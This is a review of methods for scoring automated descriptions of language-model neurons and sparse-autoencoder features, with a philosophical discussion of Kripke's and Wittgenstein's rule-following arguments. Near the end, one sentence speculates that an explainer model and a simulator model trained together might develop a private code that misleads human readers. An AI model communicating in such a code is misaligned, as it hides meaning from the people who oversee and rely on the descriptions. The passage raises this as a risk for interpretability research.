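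The examples shown to the explainer also affect the description. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. When all the passages came from the top of the activation range, the descriptions were concise but failed to cover weaker activations. Drawing passages from every part of the range could make the descriptions too broad to be informative. A feature may have no short description that fits both its strong and weak activations.

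Paulo and colleagues' fifth score is about effects. One of their features makes the model write words to do with reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description. For *intervention scoring*, they let the model write some text normally and some with the feature altered, and ask how much more likely the description z looks in light of the altered text:

S = E[ log p(z | i) ] − E[ log p(z | g) ]

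Here i is text written during the intervention, g is text written without it, and p is the probability the scoring model gives the description after reading each text. If "words about reputation" has a probability of 0.002 after normal text and 0.02 after altered text, that pair adds log 10, or about 2.3. Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of the same strength, measured by how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Otherwise, pushing a feature so hard that the model repeats one word could produce a high score, because that output is easy to describe.

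Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding all test how well a description predicts activity, so they can place it at step 2. A good intervention score places it at step 3, where a reader can predict what changing the component will do.

Researchers have mostly kept this procedure and updated the models in it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) follows Paulo and colleagues' method with Gemini 3 Flash as the explainer, and still shows it 32-token windows around a feature's strongest activations, with the activations scaled from 0 to 10. The most common score is now a form of detection from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it as the share of held-out passages for which the judging model correctly predicts whether the feature is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces the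 score to the OpenAI project and lists it alongside measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations and separates concepts.

The score does reflect real differences between models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied it to 100 neurons from each of several small language models, using ten active and ten silent passages per neuron. A model built so that few neurons are active at once scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.565 for a minimal one. Guessing would score 0.5. But the paper sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength, so this test too gives little weight to weak activations.

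The bigger change is in how models arrive at a description. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent proposes a hypothesis about a feature, tests it on new text, revises it after criticism, and ranks the competing hypotheses on seven measures. This makes it more likely that the tests will include a case like "Tuesday", which distinguishes a generalisation from a list. But if the tests only measure activity, more rounds will not get a description past step 2.

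### Testing a description on all the inputs it fits

If the description "names of days" is a universal claim, the neuron should be active on every name of a day and on nothing else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied that standard to a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 OpenAI descriptions that had scored at least 0.8.

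Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one into a sentence. If the neuron was inactive on the phrase, the description was too broad. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the description. If it didn't, the description was too narrow. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

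On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the strings that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions fit 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with neurons at random, it was 0.

One of the 300 descriptions, "days of the week", is false as a universal claim. The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, with no mention of a day.

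Such descriptions could have scored 0.8 or more because OpenAI computed the score on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the test exposes this only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction f of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − f)⁵, or about 5f when f is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues' method exposes the mistake because half of the test sentences are about 2001.

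They also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score. This is only weak evidence against the score in general, because all 300 descriptions had scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score could easily fail to rank descriptions correctly within such a narrow band. But it does mean that a score of 0.95 rather than 0.85 is no reason to prefer a description.

Huang and colleagues then tested the descriptions as claims about what the neurons do. They chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. For each concept, they found tasks that depend on it and that GPT-2 XL always gets right. One task is to complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have when the year in the prompt is 2000 should change the answer to "2001". This swap is called an interchange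 intervention. They ranked neurons by how well a description of the relevant concept had scored for them, swapped the values of the top-ranked ones, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions was about as effective as choosing them at random. The one exception was numbers, but even there a simpler method worked much better: choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant tokens in the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by that measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

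The simple alternative also uses only a record of activity, so this comparison shows that the descriptions lost information in the record about which neurons mattered. They therefore fell short even as restatements, which should at least preserve what they restate. The descriptions were more general than the record but less accurate, and they were less useful than the numbers for finding causally important neurons.

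In OpenAI's defence, it had claimed only that its descriptions capture correlations, so the causal test measures something it never claimed. Some of the errors may also be due to vague wording, which Huang and colleagues discuss at length. The neurons themselves may be the problem too. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the right way, so even a perfect description of one neuron would have failed. They concluded that researchers should study groups of neurons. Features from sparse autoencoders are one way to do that, but they raise a different problem.

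### High scores in networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network's parameters are random numbers, so the network contains no learned concepts to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on such networks to see what scores the autoencoders' features would get.

They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

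- the normal trained model
- a model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, except that the model kept its trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the start and end of the computation
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that no word had a consistent representation

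Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were scored by fuzzing. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the judging model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing would give 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped across the layers. The control stayed near 0.5, so the score can be low when there is nothing to find. On other common measures, such as how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, the random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the control.

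A random network still has a fixed vector for "Tuesday", different from the one for "table", and its random layers may well keep the two apart. A sparse autoencoder can then find a direction that is active on "Tuesday", and an explainer can describe it as "the word 'Tuesday'". This description is true and correctly predicts new activity. Heap and colleagues tested this idea on small artificial examples. They found signs that random networks preserve the sparse structure of their input and signs that they add to it, but did not settle which effect matters more in language models.

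They also found that the features of the trained and random networks differed in a way the scores did not reflect. For each feature, they computed the *entropy* of its activity over tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract things. In the random networks, it was mostly lower and did not rise in the same way.

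Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, though they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing. They point out that Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* found a clear difference in scores between a trained one-layer network and a random one. This fits their own results, in which the random versions scored relatively low in the smallest Pythia model and caught up as the models grew. Other researchers found that autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones, though concepts in chess may not be sparse the way words are. Heap and colleagues' main experiments cover only one family of models and one collection of text.

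The descriptions of the random networks do not seem to be wrong. The feature really is active on "Tuesday", and Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs. The result matters here because these descriptions are at step 2, like those for trained models, yet a random network cannot predict text and so has no competent behaviour for them to explain. These descriptions mostly reflect a regularity in the text that is preserved as the text passes through the network. To show that a description of a trained model's feature captures something more, researchers would also have to score the same model with random parameters, which Heap and colleagues recommend as a routine check.

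The result also affects how to interpret the high score of 0.866 in *Sparse Transformer*. That model was trained, and its sparsity clearly made its neurons easier to describe. But sparse features of untrained networks can be easy to describe too, so the score is evidence of how easily the neurons can be described. Showing that the model uses what the descriptions mention requires separate evidence.

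### Describing a feature by its effects

All the descriptions tested so far came from inputs. But an explainer can also work from a component's effect on the output, and Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two approaches. They covered about 12,000 features and neurons in versions of Gemma-2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. The explainer received one of three kinds of data:

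- **MaxAct:** the inputs on which the feature is most active, as in the usual method.
- **VocabProj:** the tokens that the feature would make most and least likely if it acted directly on the model's output. This takes a single multiplication of the feature's direction by the model's output weights.
- **TokenChange:** the tokens whose scores change the most when researchers fix the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random passages.

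Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model containing the feature wrote text with that feature amplified and, separately, with each of two random features amplified. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the text that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

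Each approach was better at its own test, often by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in the Llama chat model, descriptions from inputs passed the input test 86 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for VocabProj and 74 per cent for TokenChange. On the output test, for one set of Gemma-2 features, descriptions from inputs passed 49 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for VocabProj and 55 per cent for TokenChange. Descriptions that drew on all three kinds of data generally did best on both tests.

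Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested descriptions that another group had chosen from several candidates by simulation score. These scored highest on the input test, at 90 per cent, but lower than the descriptions based on outputs on the output test. So choosing descriptions by simulation score makes them better at predicting activity, but not a good guide to effects.

Both tests are lenient. A description passes the input test if five sentences that fit it have a higher average activation than five that don't, so "days of the week" could pass even for the neuron that Huang and colleagues found inactive on "Thursday". A description passes the output test if it fits the text produced by amplifying its feature better than it fits the texts from two random features, so "something about conflict" might pass for a feature that promotes a single word. The output test also amplifies the feature at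 every token, well beyond its usual range in some runs, and the effect may differ from the feature's effect in normal use.

In one of their examples, the inputs that activate a feature are mostly sentences about competition in business and finance, while amplifying the feature makes words about war more likely. Neither fact suggests the other, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The description from inputs belongs at step 2. The description from TokenChange belongs at step 3 because it describes what an intervention will do. VocabProj falls between the two because it involves no intervention, so its descriptions are predictions about step 3 that the output test may or may not confirm. EleutherAI had found a similar feature, active on an apparently meaningless mixture of function words and punctuation. Its explainer could not interpret the inputs alone,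 but found the pattern once it was given the information that the feature promotes "she" and "her".

Descriptions written from outputs also provide some of the best evidence that a description can do more than restate activity. Some features of Gemma-2 were "dead", meaning that nobody had found any input that activated them, so there was no record of activity to restate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described some of these features from their outputs, used the descriptions to guess what might activate them, and found inputs that did. A reader learns something new about a feature from a description that leads to a correct prediction of this kind. Such a description still does not reach step 4. For example, "Promotes words about war in sentences about business" covers the feature's inputs and outputs, but not which earlier components detect the business setting or which later ones turn the feature's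 activity into the word "war".

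## Why a rule, and a description, can be read in many ways

Two philosophical arguments give reasons to doubt that a description such as "names of days" settles what a neuron does. The first, underdetermination, is about evidence. Any finite record of the neuron's activity fits many descriptions that disagree about untested cases. The second, the regress of interpretations, is about meaning. A reader could take a description in several ways, and any note explaining how to take it could also be read in several ways. The two are easy to confuse because discussions of Wittgenstein include both, but answering one may not answer the other.

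### Plus and quus

The best-known version of the first argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, restate it using the sum 68 + 57. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Everyone has worked out only finitely many sums. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57.
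2. Define a function called "quus": x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise.
3. All of the person's past answers are correct for addition and also correct for quus.
4. So the past answers do not show whether the person meant addition or quus by "plus".
5. Nothing else about the person shows it either.
6. So there is no fact about the person that makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that fits what they meant by "plus".

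Kripke asked what makes it true that a person's word "plus" stands for addition. He did not doubt that 68 + 57 is 125. The first four steps are about evidence and are hard to dispute, but step 5 is a much stronger claim. Kripke defends it by considering other facts that might settle what the person means, such as how they are disposed to answer, and rejecting each.

Only the first four steps carry over to a neuron's behaviour. A network's weights determine how active each neuron will be on every possible input, so there is a fact about what the neuron would do even on inputs nobody has tested. A neuron also cannot make a mistake the way a person can. Someone who means addition and answers 5 has got the sum wrong, but if a neuron described as "days of the week" is inactive on "Thursday", the description is wrong.

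### A deviant description with the same score

Consider two descriptions of the neuron that fires on names of days:

- names of days
- names of days in texts dated before 2031, and names of months in texts dated after that

If a text's date is the day someone wrote it, every text available in October 2026 falls under the first half of the second description, so the two descriptions give the same prediction for every token that researchers can test. The correlation score depends only on the true and predicted activations, so it must be the same for both descriptions if the simulator applies them correctly. The same is true of detection and fuzzing scores. Surprisal and embedding scores also depend on the wording, so they might well favour the shorter description even though both predict the same activity.

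A neuron's input depends only on the tokens, not on when someone wrote the text, so it is more natural to read the deviant description as referring to a date printed in the text. A researcher could test that version now by typing "4 March 2032" above a paragraph that mentions Tuesday. If the neuron fired on "Tuesday" as usual, the deviant description would be false.

But when a test refutes a description, it is easy to write another that fits the results, such as "names of days in every passage tested so far, and names of months in all other passages". The next test may refute that too, and then a third description will fit the larger set of results. Researchers also cannot test every input. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them at once, so the number of full-length inputs has more than 4,800 digits.

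Nobody would seriously propose the description with the months in it, but any good reason to reject it, such as its complexity, has to come from something other than the score. A true description of a real neuron, the erratic "days of the week" neuron that Huang and colleagues examined, might also look almost as contrived as the one about 2031.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Researchers have also encountered underdetermination without inventing strange predicates. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They ran about 625,000 sentences through the model and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each neuron. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random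 sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date, such as an announcement about a football stadium on 16 June 2006. In the novels, its top sentences included a character taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat and someone taking a business card from a pocket. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have confidently given a clear description that did not fit the other two.

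This neuron was not unusual. Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Directions chosen at random in the activation space had patterns in 82 per cent of their sets, about the same as neurons. So a visible pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that the model uses the direction as a unit of meaning.

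Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, and a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The top sentences for a direction therefore lie at the edge of each region, and there is no reason for the edges of different regions to have anything in common. Second, sentences close together in this space tend to be alike, so the few at an edge often share a topic even if the direction as a whole does not correspond to that topic. Third, people see patterns too readily. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per direction, while another found 0.56.

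They did find some directions with a more consistent meaning. For 915 common tokens, they checked whether the token's frequency steadily rose or fell as a neuron's activation increased. It did for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs in each collection, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance, but for only about 2 per cent of pairs in all four collections at once.

A score computed on held-out text from the same collection would not have exposed the problem. The songs description might have predicted neuron 221's activity on new Quora questions very well. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial defence of neuron descriptions on this point. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which are likely to behave more consistently than neurons in general.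 Each set of top examples came from at least two of the many smaller datasets that make up its corpus, The Pile. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

More data can help here, although it cannot solve Kripke's problem. Someone who tests neuron 221 on novels will discover that "questions about songs" is too narrow, and testing on a fourth and fifth collection would remove more mistakes. The record would still be finite, and many descriptions would fit it.

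### Networks that add only up to a point

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to question how researchers test language models for generalisation. Training examples, like the person's past sums, are finite and fit many rules. A good result on new examples that resemble the training data only adds a few more cases to this finite set. Addition is a convenient test because the rule stays the same as the numbers get longer.

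Barman and colleagues found that models were almost always right on additions of the lengths used in training, but that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range over which a model succeeded, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. Barman and colleagues argue that the collapse can't be explained by long sums being harder, as they are even for people who know how to add. Limits of memory or precision should cause a gradual decline, and the one they found was more abrupt.

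They therefore propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and apply it, in addition to counting correct answers. In one test, they paired each of 214 school mathematics problems with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. The model has to write down the general function behind the original problem and then apply it to the variant's numbers.

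Kripke's plus/quus argument is compatible with any later answer, so it does not predict the collapse, although Barman and colleagues write as if it did. If a model had added correctly at every length anyone tried, the sceptic could still have defined a version of quus that differs from addition at some greater length. The collapse is therefore evidence about these models and does not support the sceptic, but it does show that a quus-like description can be the true one. Someone who had seen only short sums might have written "this model adds", when "it adds numbers up to a certain length and fails beyond that" would have been clumsier but more accurate.

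### The signpost

So far, the meaning of each description has been clear enough. "Names of days" and its rival with months both lead to definite predictions, and the difficulty is knowing which is true. But the regress of interpretations arises even when there is only one description.

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks how a signpost shows a walker where to go. It might direct the walker along the road, along the footpath or across country, and nothing in the post itself rules out walking in the opposite direction from where its finger points. In another example, a builder uses a table that pairs written signs with pictures of building stones, and reads straight across from each sign to a picture. Someone could add arrows to show how to read the table, but different arrows would pair the signs with different pictures, and we can imagine further rules for reading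 the arrows.

The same thing happens when the explanation is in words. Suppose a speaker explains that by "Moses" he means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. A listener can ask what he means by "Egypt" and "the Israelites", and Wittgenstein adds that the listener could keep asking even about words like "red" and "sweet".

As an argument in steps:

1. A sign, considered on its own, can be taken in more than one way.
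2. So if a sign is to direct someone to do one thing rather than another, something must settle how to take it.
3. What settles this is an interpretation, meaning a further expression that states how to take the sign.
4. The interpretation is also a sign, so by step 1 it can be taken in more than one way.
5. It therefore needs an interpretation of its own, and so on without end. Nothing in the series settles how to take the first sign.

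In sections 198 and 201 of the book, Wittgenstein draws the consequence that any action agrees with a rule on some interpretation of it and breaks the rule on another. If we had only interpretations to go on, it would make no sense to say that anyone had followed the rule or broken it. Wittgenstein presents this as a misunderstanding and traces it to step 3.

People often treat the two arguments as one because Kripke's sceptic uses the second to defend the first. If the person insists that "plus" meant counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together, the sceptic replies that "count" might have meant something that gives the same result as counting only when the heaps are small. This is the signpost argument again, because "count" was offered as the interpretation of "plus" and can itself be interpreted in more than one way.

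Still, each difficulty can arise without the other. If someone had a complete table of the neuron's activation on every possible input, the neuron's activity would no longer be underdetermined, but a reader of the description "names of days" would still have to decide which rows of the table it covered. If instead everyone agreed on exactly which words the description covered, the regress would not arise, but the neuron might still fail to match the description on the next text.

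### A tortoise and a dictionary

The regress does not come from vague words. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) constructs a similar one in logic, where all the terms are clear. The Tortoise has Achilles write down two premises from Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise then challenges Achilles to make it accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other.

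The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to grant this as well, and writes it down as C. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but not that if all three are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds this as D. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps.

Achilles's mistake is to treat the step from premises to conclusion as one more premise. A researcher could make the same mistake with a simulator that has to predict a high activation for the word "Tuesday" from the description "names of days". The researcher could add to its prompt, "If the word fits the description, predict a high activation." That might well improve the predictions, but only because the simulator acts on the instruction, which is itself one more piece of text it has to apply.

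In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other words the learner doesn't understand, so the search never reaches a meaning. Learning Chinese this way would be very hard for someone who already spoke another language, and Harnad thinks it would be impossible as a first language. Because the dictionary is finite, the learner eventually returns to words already looked up, but this helps no more than an endless series of new words would.

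The comparison with component descriptions is limited. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) notes that the regress does not arise for a reader who already knows enough of the defining words. Anyone who reads the description "names of days" in English knows what a day is. Harnad was concerned with computer systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that he did not aim his problem at neural networks, which he hoped would help to solve it. So his argument does not show that a simulator attaches no meaning to a description.

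His dictionary better illustrates what can go wrong in a long chain of automatic labels. In Patel and colleagues' system, for example, the name of a group of features is based on descriptions of those features. If nobody checks the name against the activations or the model's behaviour, it is defined only by other text.

### How to take "names of days"

The way a simulator takes a description can make a large difference to the score. Suppose one simulator takes "names of days" to cover only the days of the week, while another also includes named holidays. The neuron is active only on "Friday" in these four tokens:

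| Token | Friday | Christmas | Easter | was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted by the first simulator | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted by the second simulator | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The description scores 1 with the first simulator and 0.33 with the second. The words and the neuron are the same in both cases, so the score depends on how the simulator interprets the description.

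Each addition to a description removes a possible misunderstanding but introduces new words that could be misunderstood. For example, "names of the seven days of the week" excludes Christmas, but a reader may still wonder whether it covers the abbreviation "Sun", the character called Friday in *Robinson Crusoe*, or a "Black Friday" sale that lasts two weeks. The explainer could add "in full, and only when they refer to a day", but then someone has to decide whether "Black Friday" refers to a day.

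Huang and colleagues ran into this ambiguity while testing OpenAI's descriptions. To check a description such as "years between 2000 and 2003", they had to decide whether "between" includes the endpoints. They decided that it does, and noted in a footnote that "the explanations often need their own explanations". They treated the meaning of a description as the set of all strings that fit it. That set is infinite, since it also contains phrases like "the year before 2002", so they tested a finite sample. They removed ambiguous sentences from the test, so their reported error rates exclude the cases where the wording was most open to dispute.

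Many of the descriptions are unclear in ordinary ways. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" is ambiguous. It could mean all punctuation that ends a sentence, with the full stop as the main example, or full stops alone, so a reader cannot tell whether to expect the neuron to be active on a question mark. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" is vague, because it isn't clear how closely related to pizza a food has to be. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions, covering over 90,000 neurons, contain the phrase "related to". The meaning of "between" depends on context, since people include the end points in some conversations and exclude them in others.

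Huang and colleagues point out that these same properties make natural language useful. People can talk about almost anything with a modest vocabulary because they adjust the meanings of words as they go. If a colleague wrote "specifically periods", one could ask what she meant, but the methods that Huang and colleagues examined leave nobody to ask. A vague description may also hide a difference in function. "Numerical values" might fit both a first-layer neuron that detects numbers and a middle-layer neuron that helps compare them.

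They considered restricting explainers to a more precise fragment of English, but readers would then need training to understand it, which would remove the main advantage of using English. They suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better. A short program that checks each word against a list of seven strings would settle the cases of "Christmas" and "Sun". Using code deals with vagueness, ambiguity and context, which are faults of particular descriptions that a better writer could reduce. It does not answer the regress argument, because by step 1 a line of code is as much a sign as a line of English.

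### "Gavagai" and partial interpretation

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Rémy Demichelis concludes from these arguments that nobody will ever fully explain a neural network and that only partial interpretations are possible.

Demichelis begins with a story the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine told in 1960. A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language, who points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", or it might refer to the rabbit's ears, whiskers or posture. He thinks that a network learning from labelled examples is in the linguist's position. If every wolf in its training photographs stands in snow, the network may learn to apply the label "wolf" to snow.

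An explainer model is in much the same position when it has to describe what a list of occasions on which a neuron was active have in common. More occasions would rule out some hypotheses, just as the linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and see whether the speaker still said "gavagai". But pointing would not rule out "undetached rabbit parts", one of Quine's own rival translations, because anyone who points to a rabbit is also pointing to some of its parts. Similarly, "names of days" and "names of the seven parts of a week" pick out the same words in every text, so no record of activity could decide between them, although either would predict activity equally well.

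Demichelis then turns to Wittgenstein. We can list rules for calling something a cat, but applying them requires an interpretation, which consists of more rules. He concludes that people apply words through practice rather than by a rule, and that networks trained on examples do the same, so the rule by which a network labels an image does not exist. He even says that it makes no sense to ask why a certain neuron gives a certain result. He still thinks interpretation is worth having, and that it would be unacceptable in a liberal society not to attempt it when these systems can discriminate against people.

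The weakest part of this argument is that he reserves the word "explanation" for accounts with "the total absence of ambiguity required by mathematics". By that standard, nobody has ever explained anything in ordinary language, including why a thermometer's mercury dips in hot water. Wittgenstein does not support this standard. In section 88 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he observes that "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly well as an explanation, and that "inexact" does not mean "unusable".

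Even if a network applies labels without a rule, there may still be an explanation of why it applied a particular label. A cyclist may be unable to state any rule for keeping her balance, but a physicist can still explain why she stays upright. An argument about how words are applied does not settle whether researchers can explain a neuron's activity by tracing its causes.

The premises also don't show that interpretation is *partial*. If the regress were sound, no interpretation, partial or complete, would have a definite meaning. Demichelis separately argues that a useful map has to leave out most of the territory, which does support partiality. But that argument concerns how much detail a description can hold, and it would apply even to a description whose meaning nobody disputed.

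## Replies to the regress of interpretations

Taken at face value, the regress of interpretations implies that no sign, and so no description, has a definite meaning. Hardly anyone accepts this. Kripke himself called the conclusion of his sceptical argument "insane and intolerable" (*Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). Philosophers disagree about what stops the regress.

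Wright (2012) distinguishes two questions that a reply might answer: how someone can tell which rule they have been following, and how they can tell what a rule they already grasp requires in a new case. For example, someone unsure whether "names of days" includes holidays does not know which rule the phrase states. Even if they were sure that it means the days of the week, they might still not know whether the rule covers "Black Friday".

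### Understanding that is not interpretation

Wittgenstein replies in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, right after stating the paradox, that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp when they follow or break the rule in actual cases. McDowell (1984) builds on this remark and thinks the regress refutes only the assumption that produced it, that nobody can understand a sign without interpreting it. Someone who grew up with signposts can follow one without first putting into words how she understands it, though she could perhaps do so.

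The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the difficulty as three claims that each seem true but conflict:

- What a speaker means by "plus" guides her use of the word.
- It is possible to interpret what she means in more than one way.
- Nothing that is open to several interpretations can guide anyone.

McDowell rejects the second claim. He argues that although the word "plus" is open to several interpretations, the speaker's understanding of it is not a further sign that needs interpreting.

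The main objection is that this leaves the guidance unexplained. Paul Boghossian argues that acting on a rule involves inferring what it requires in the case at hand. Inferring is itself a way of following a rule, so the regress starts again, as it did for Carroll's Achilles. Alexander Miller, drawing on McDowell, replies that a trained person applies the rule directly, without inference. But he also holds that philosophers cannot explain the training in more basic terms, and critics may feel that this names the problem without solving it. Zalabardo (2003) also disputes McDowell's reading of Wittgenstein, arguing in *Wittgenstein on Accord* that both it and Kripke's fail.

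The reply is more convincing for descriptions of neurons than these disputes suggest. A simulator given the description "names of days" and the word "Tuesday" predicts an activation. It may first write out an interpretation of the description, but it eventually has to predict, and that step is a computation rather than another sentence. So something other than more text can settle how a model takes a description. However, McDowell was writing about people brought up in a practice, and the computation shows only how the simulator took the description, not whether it took it correctly.

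Section 87 of the *Investigations* also says that an explanation serves to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, and that it need not prevent every misunderstanding someone can imagine. By this standard, the description "names of days" needs the addition "of the week" only if its readers actually expect the neuron to be active on "Christmas".

Researchers can test a description by asking readers to use it. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, gave 24 people with expertise in AI descriptions of 12 features from GPT-2. For each feature, the participants wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. One feature was active on times followed by "p.m.". Its English description mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format". One participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out the "p.m." that the feature required.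 Another feature was active on "expected to", and its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant therefore wrote, as a near miss, a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase, but it activated the feature strongly. Both readers made ordinary mistakes that a better description would have prevented. Wittgenstein's standard does not require the writer to also rule out readings such as "p.m. until 2031".

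### Shared practice

Kripke calls his own answer a *sceptical solution*. He concedes that no fact about a speaker makes it true that the speaker means addition by "plus", and instead describes when people are entitled to say that he does. Roughly, the speaker's answers have to agree with the community's often enough, especially on easy sums, and even his mistakes should look like attempts at the same procedure. Being able to say this of people is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way she does.

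Boghossian objects that this account doesn't need the community. If Smith knows he is too drunk to add, it would be absurd for him to require Jones's answers to match his own before crediting Jones with knowing addition. Smith wants to know whether Jones usually gives the sum, a condition that involves no one else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a deeper objection. Even if sentences about meaning have some purpose other than stating facts, they still have correct and incorrect uses. The sceptic can then ask what makes one set of conditions for their use the right one when a quus-like set also fits everything anyone has done so far.

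If practice fixes meaning, it is unclear whose practice applies when one model writes a description and another reads it. Both models learned English from text that people wrote, so the word "days" comes with a long history of human use. But Barman and colleagues point out that an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test has only a benchmark, which records past judgments about a fixed set of cases.

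The scoring procedure does not correct a simulator that misreads a description. If the simulator predicts that a day-of-the-week neuron will be active on "Christmas", the description gets a lower score, but nobody tells the simulator that it has misread the English. A misreading shared by the explainer and the simulator is harder to notice. Suppose a neuron is active on weekdays and holidays alike, the explainer calls both "names of days", and the simulator reads the phrase the same way. The description will score well but mislead most human readers. This could happen more easily if the same model does both jobs, as GPT-4 did for OpenAI, and two models trained together might even develop a private code. The relevant practice is that of the people who will use the description, and the score reflects it only if someone checks the simulator's readings against theirs.

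### Dispositions, and a function for each reader

A third group of philosophers look for the missing fact in what speakers are disposed to do. In the simplest version, Jones means addition by "plus" because he would answer any question of the form "What is x plus y?" with the sum. Unlike his past answers, this disposition covers sums he has never seen. Kripke makes three objections to this view.

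One objection to dispositional accounts of meaning is that dispositions are finite. Jones has no disposition to add numbers so long that he would die before he could read them, so he might equally mean a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Boghossian answers that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that he has the potential to be world champion.

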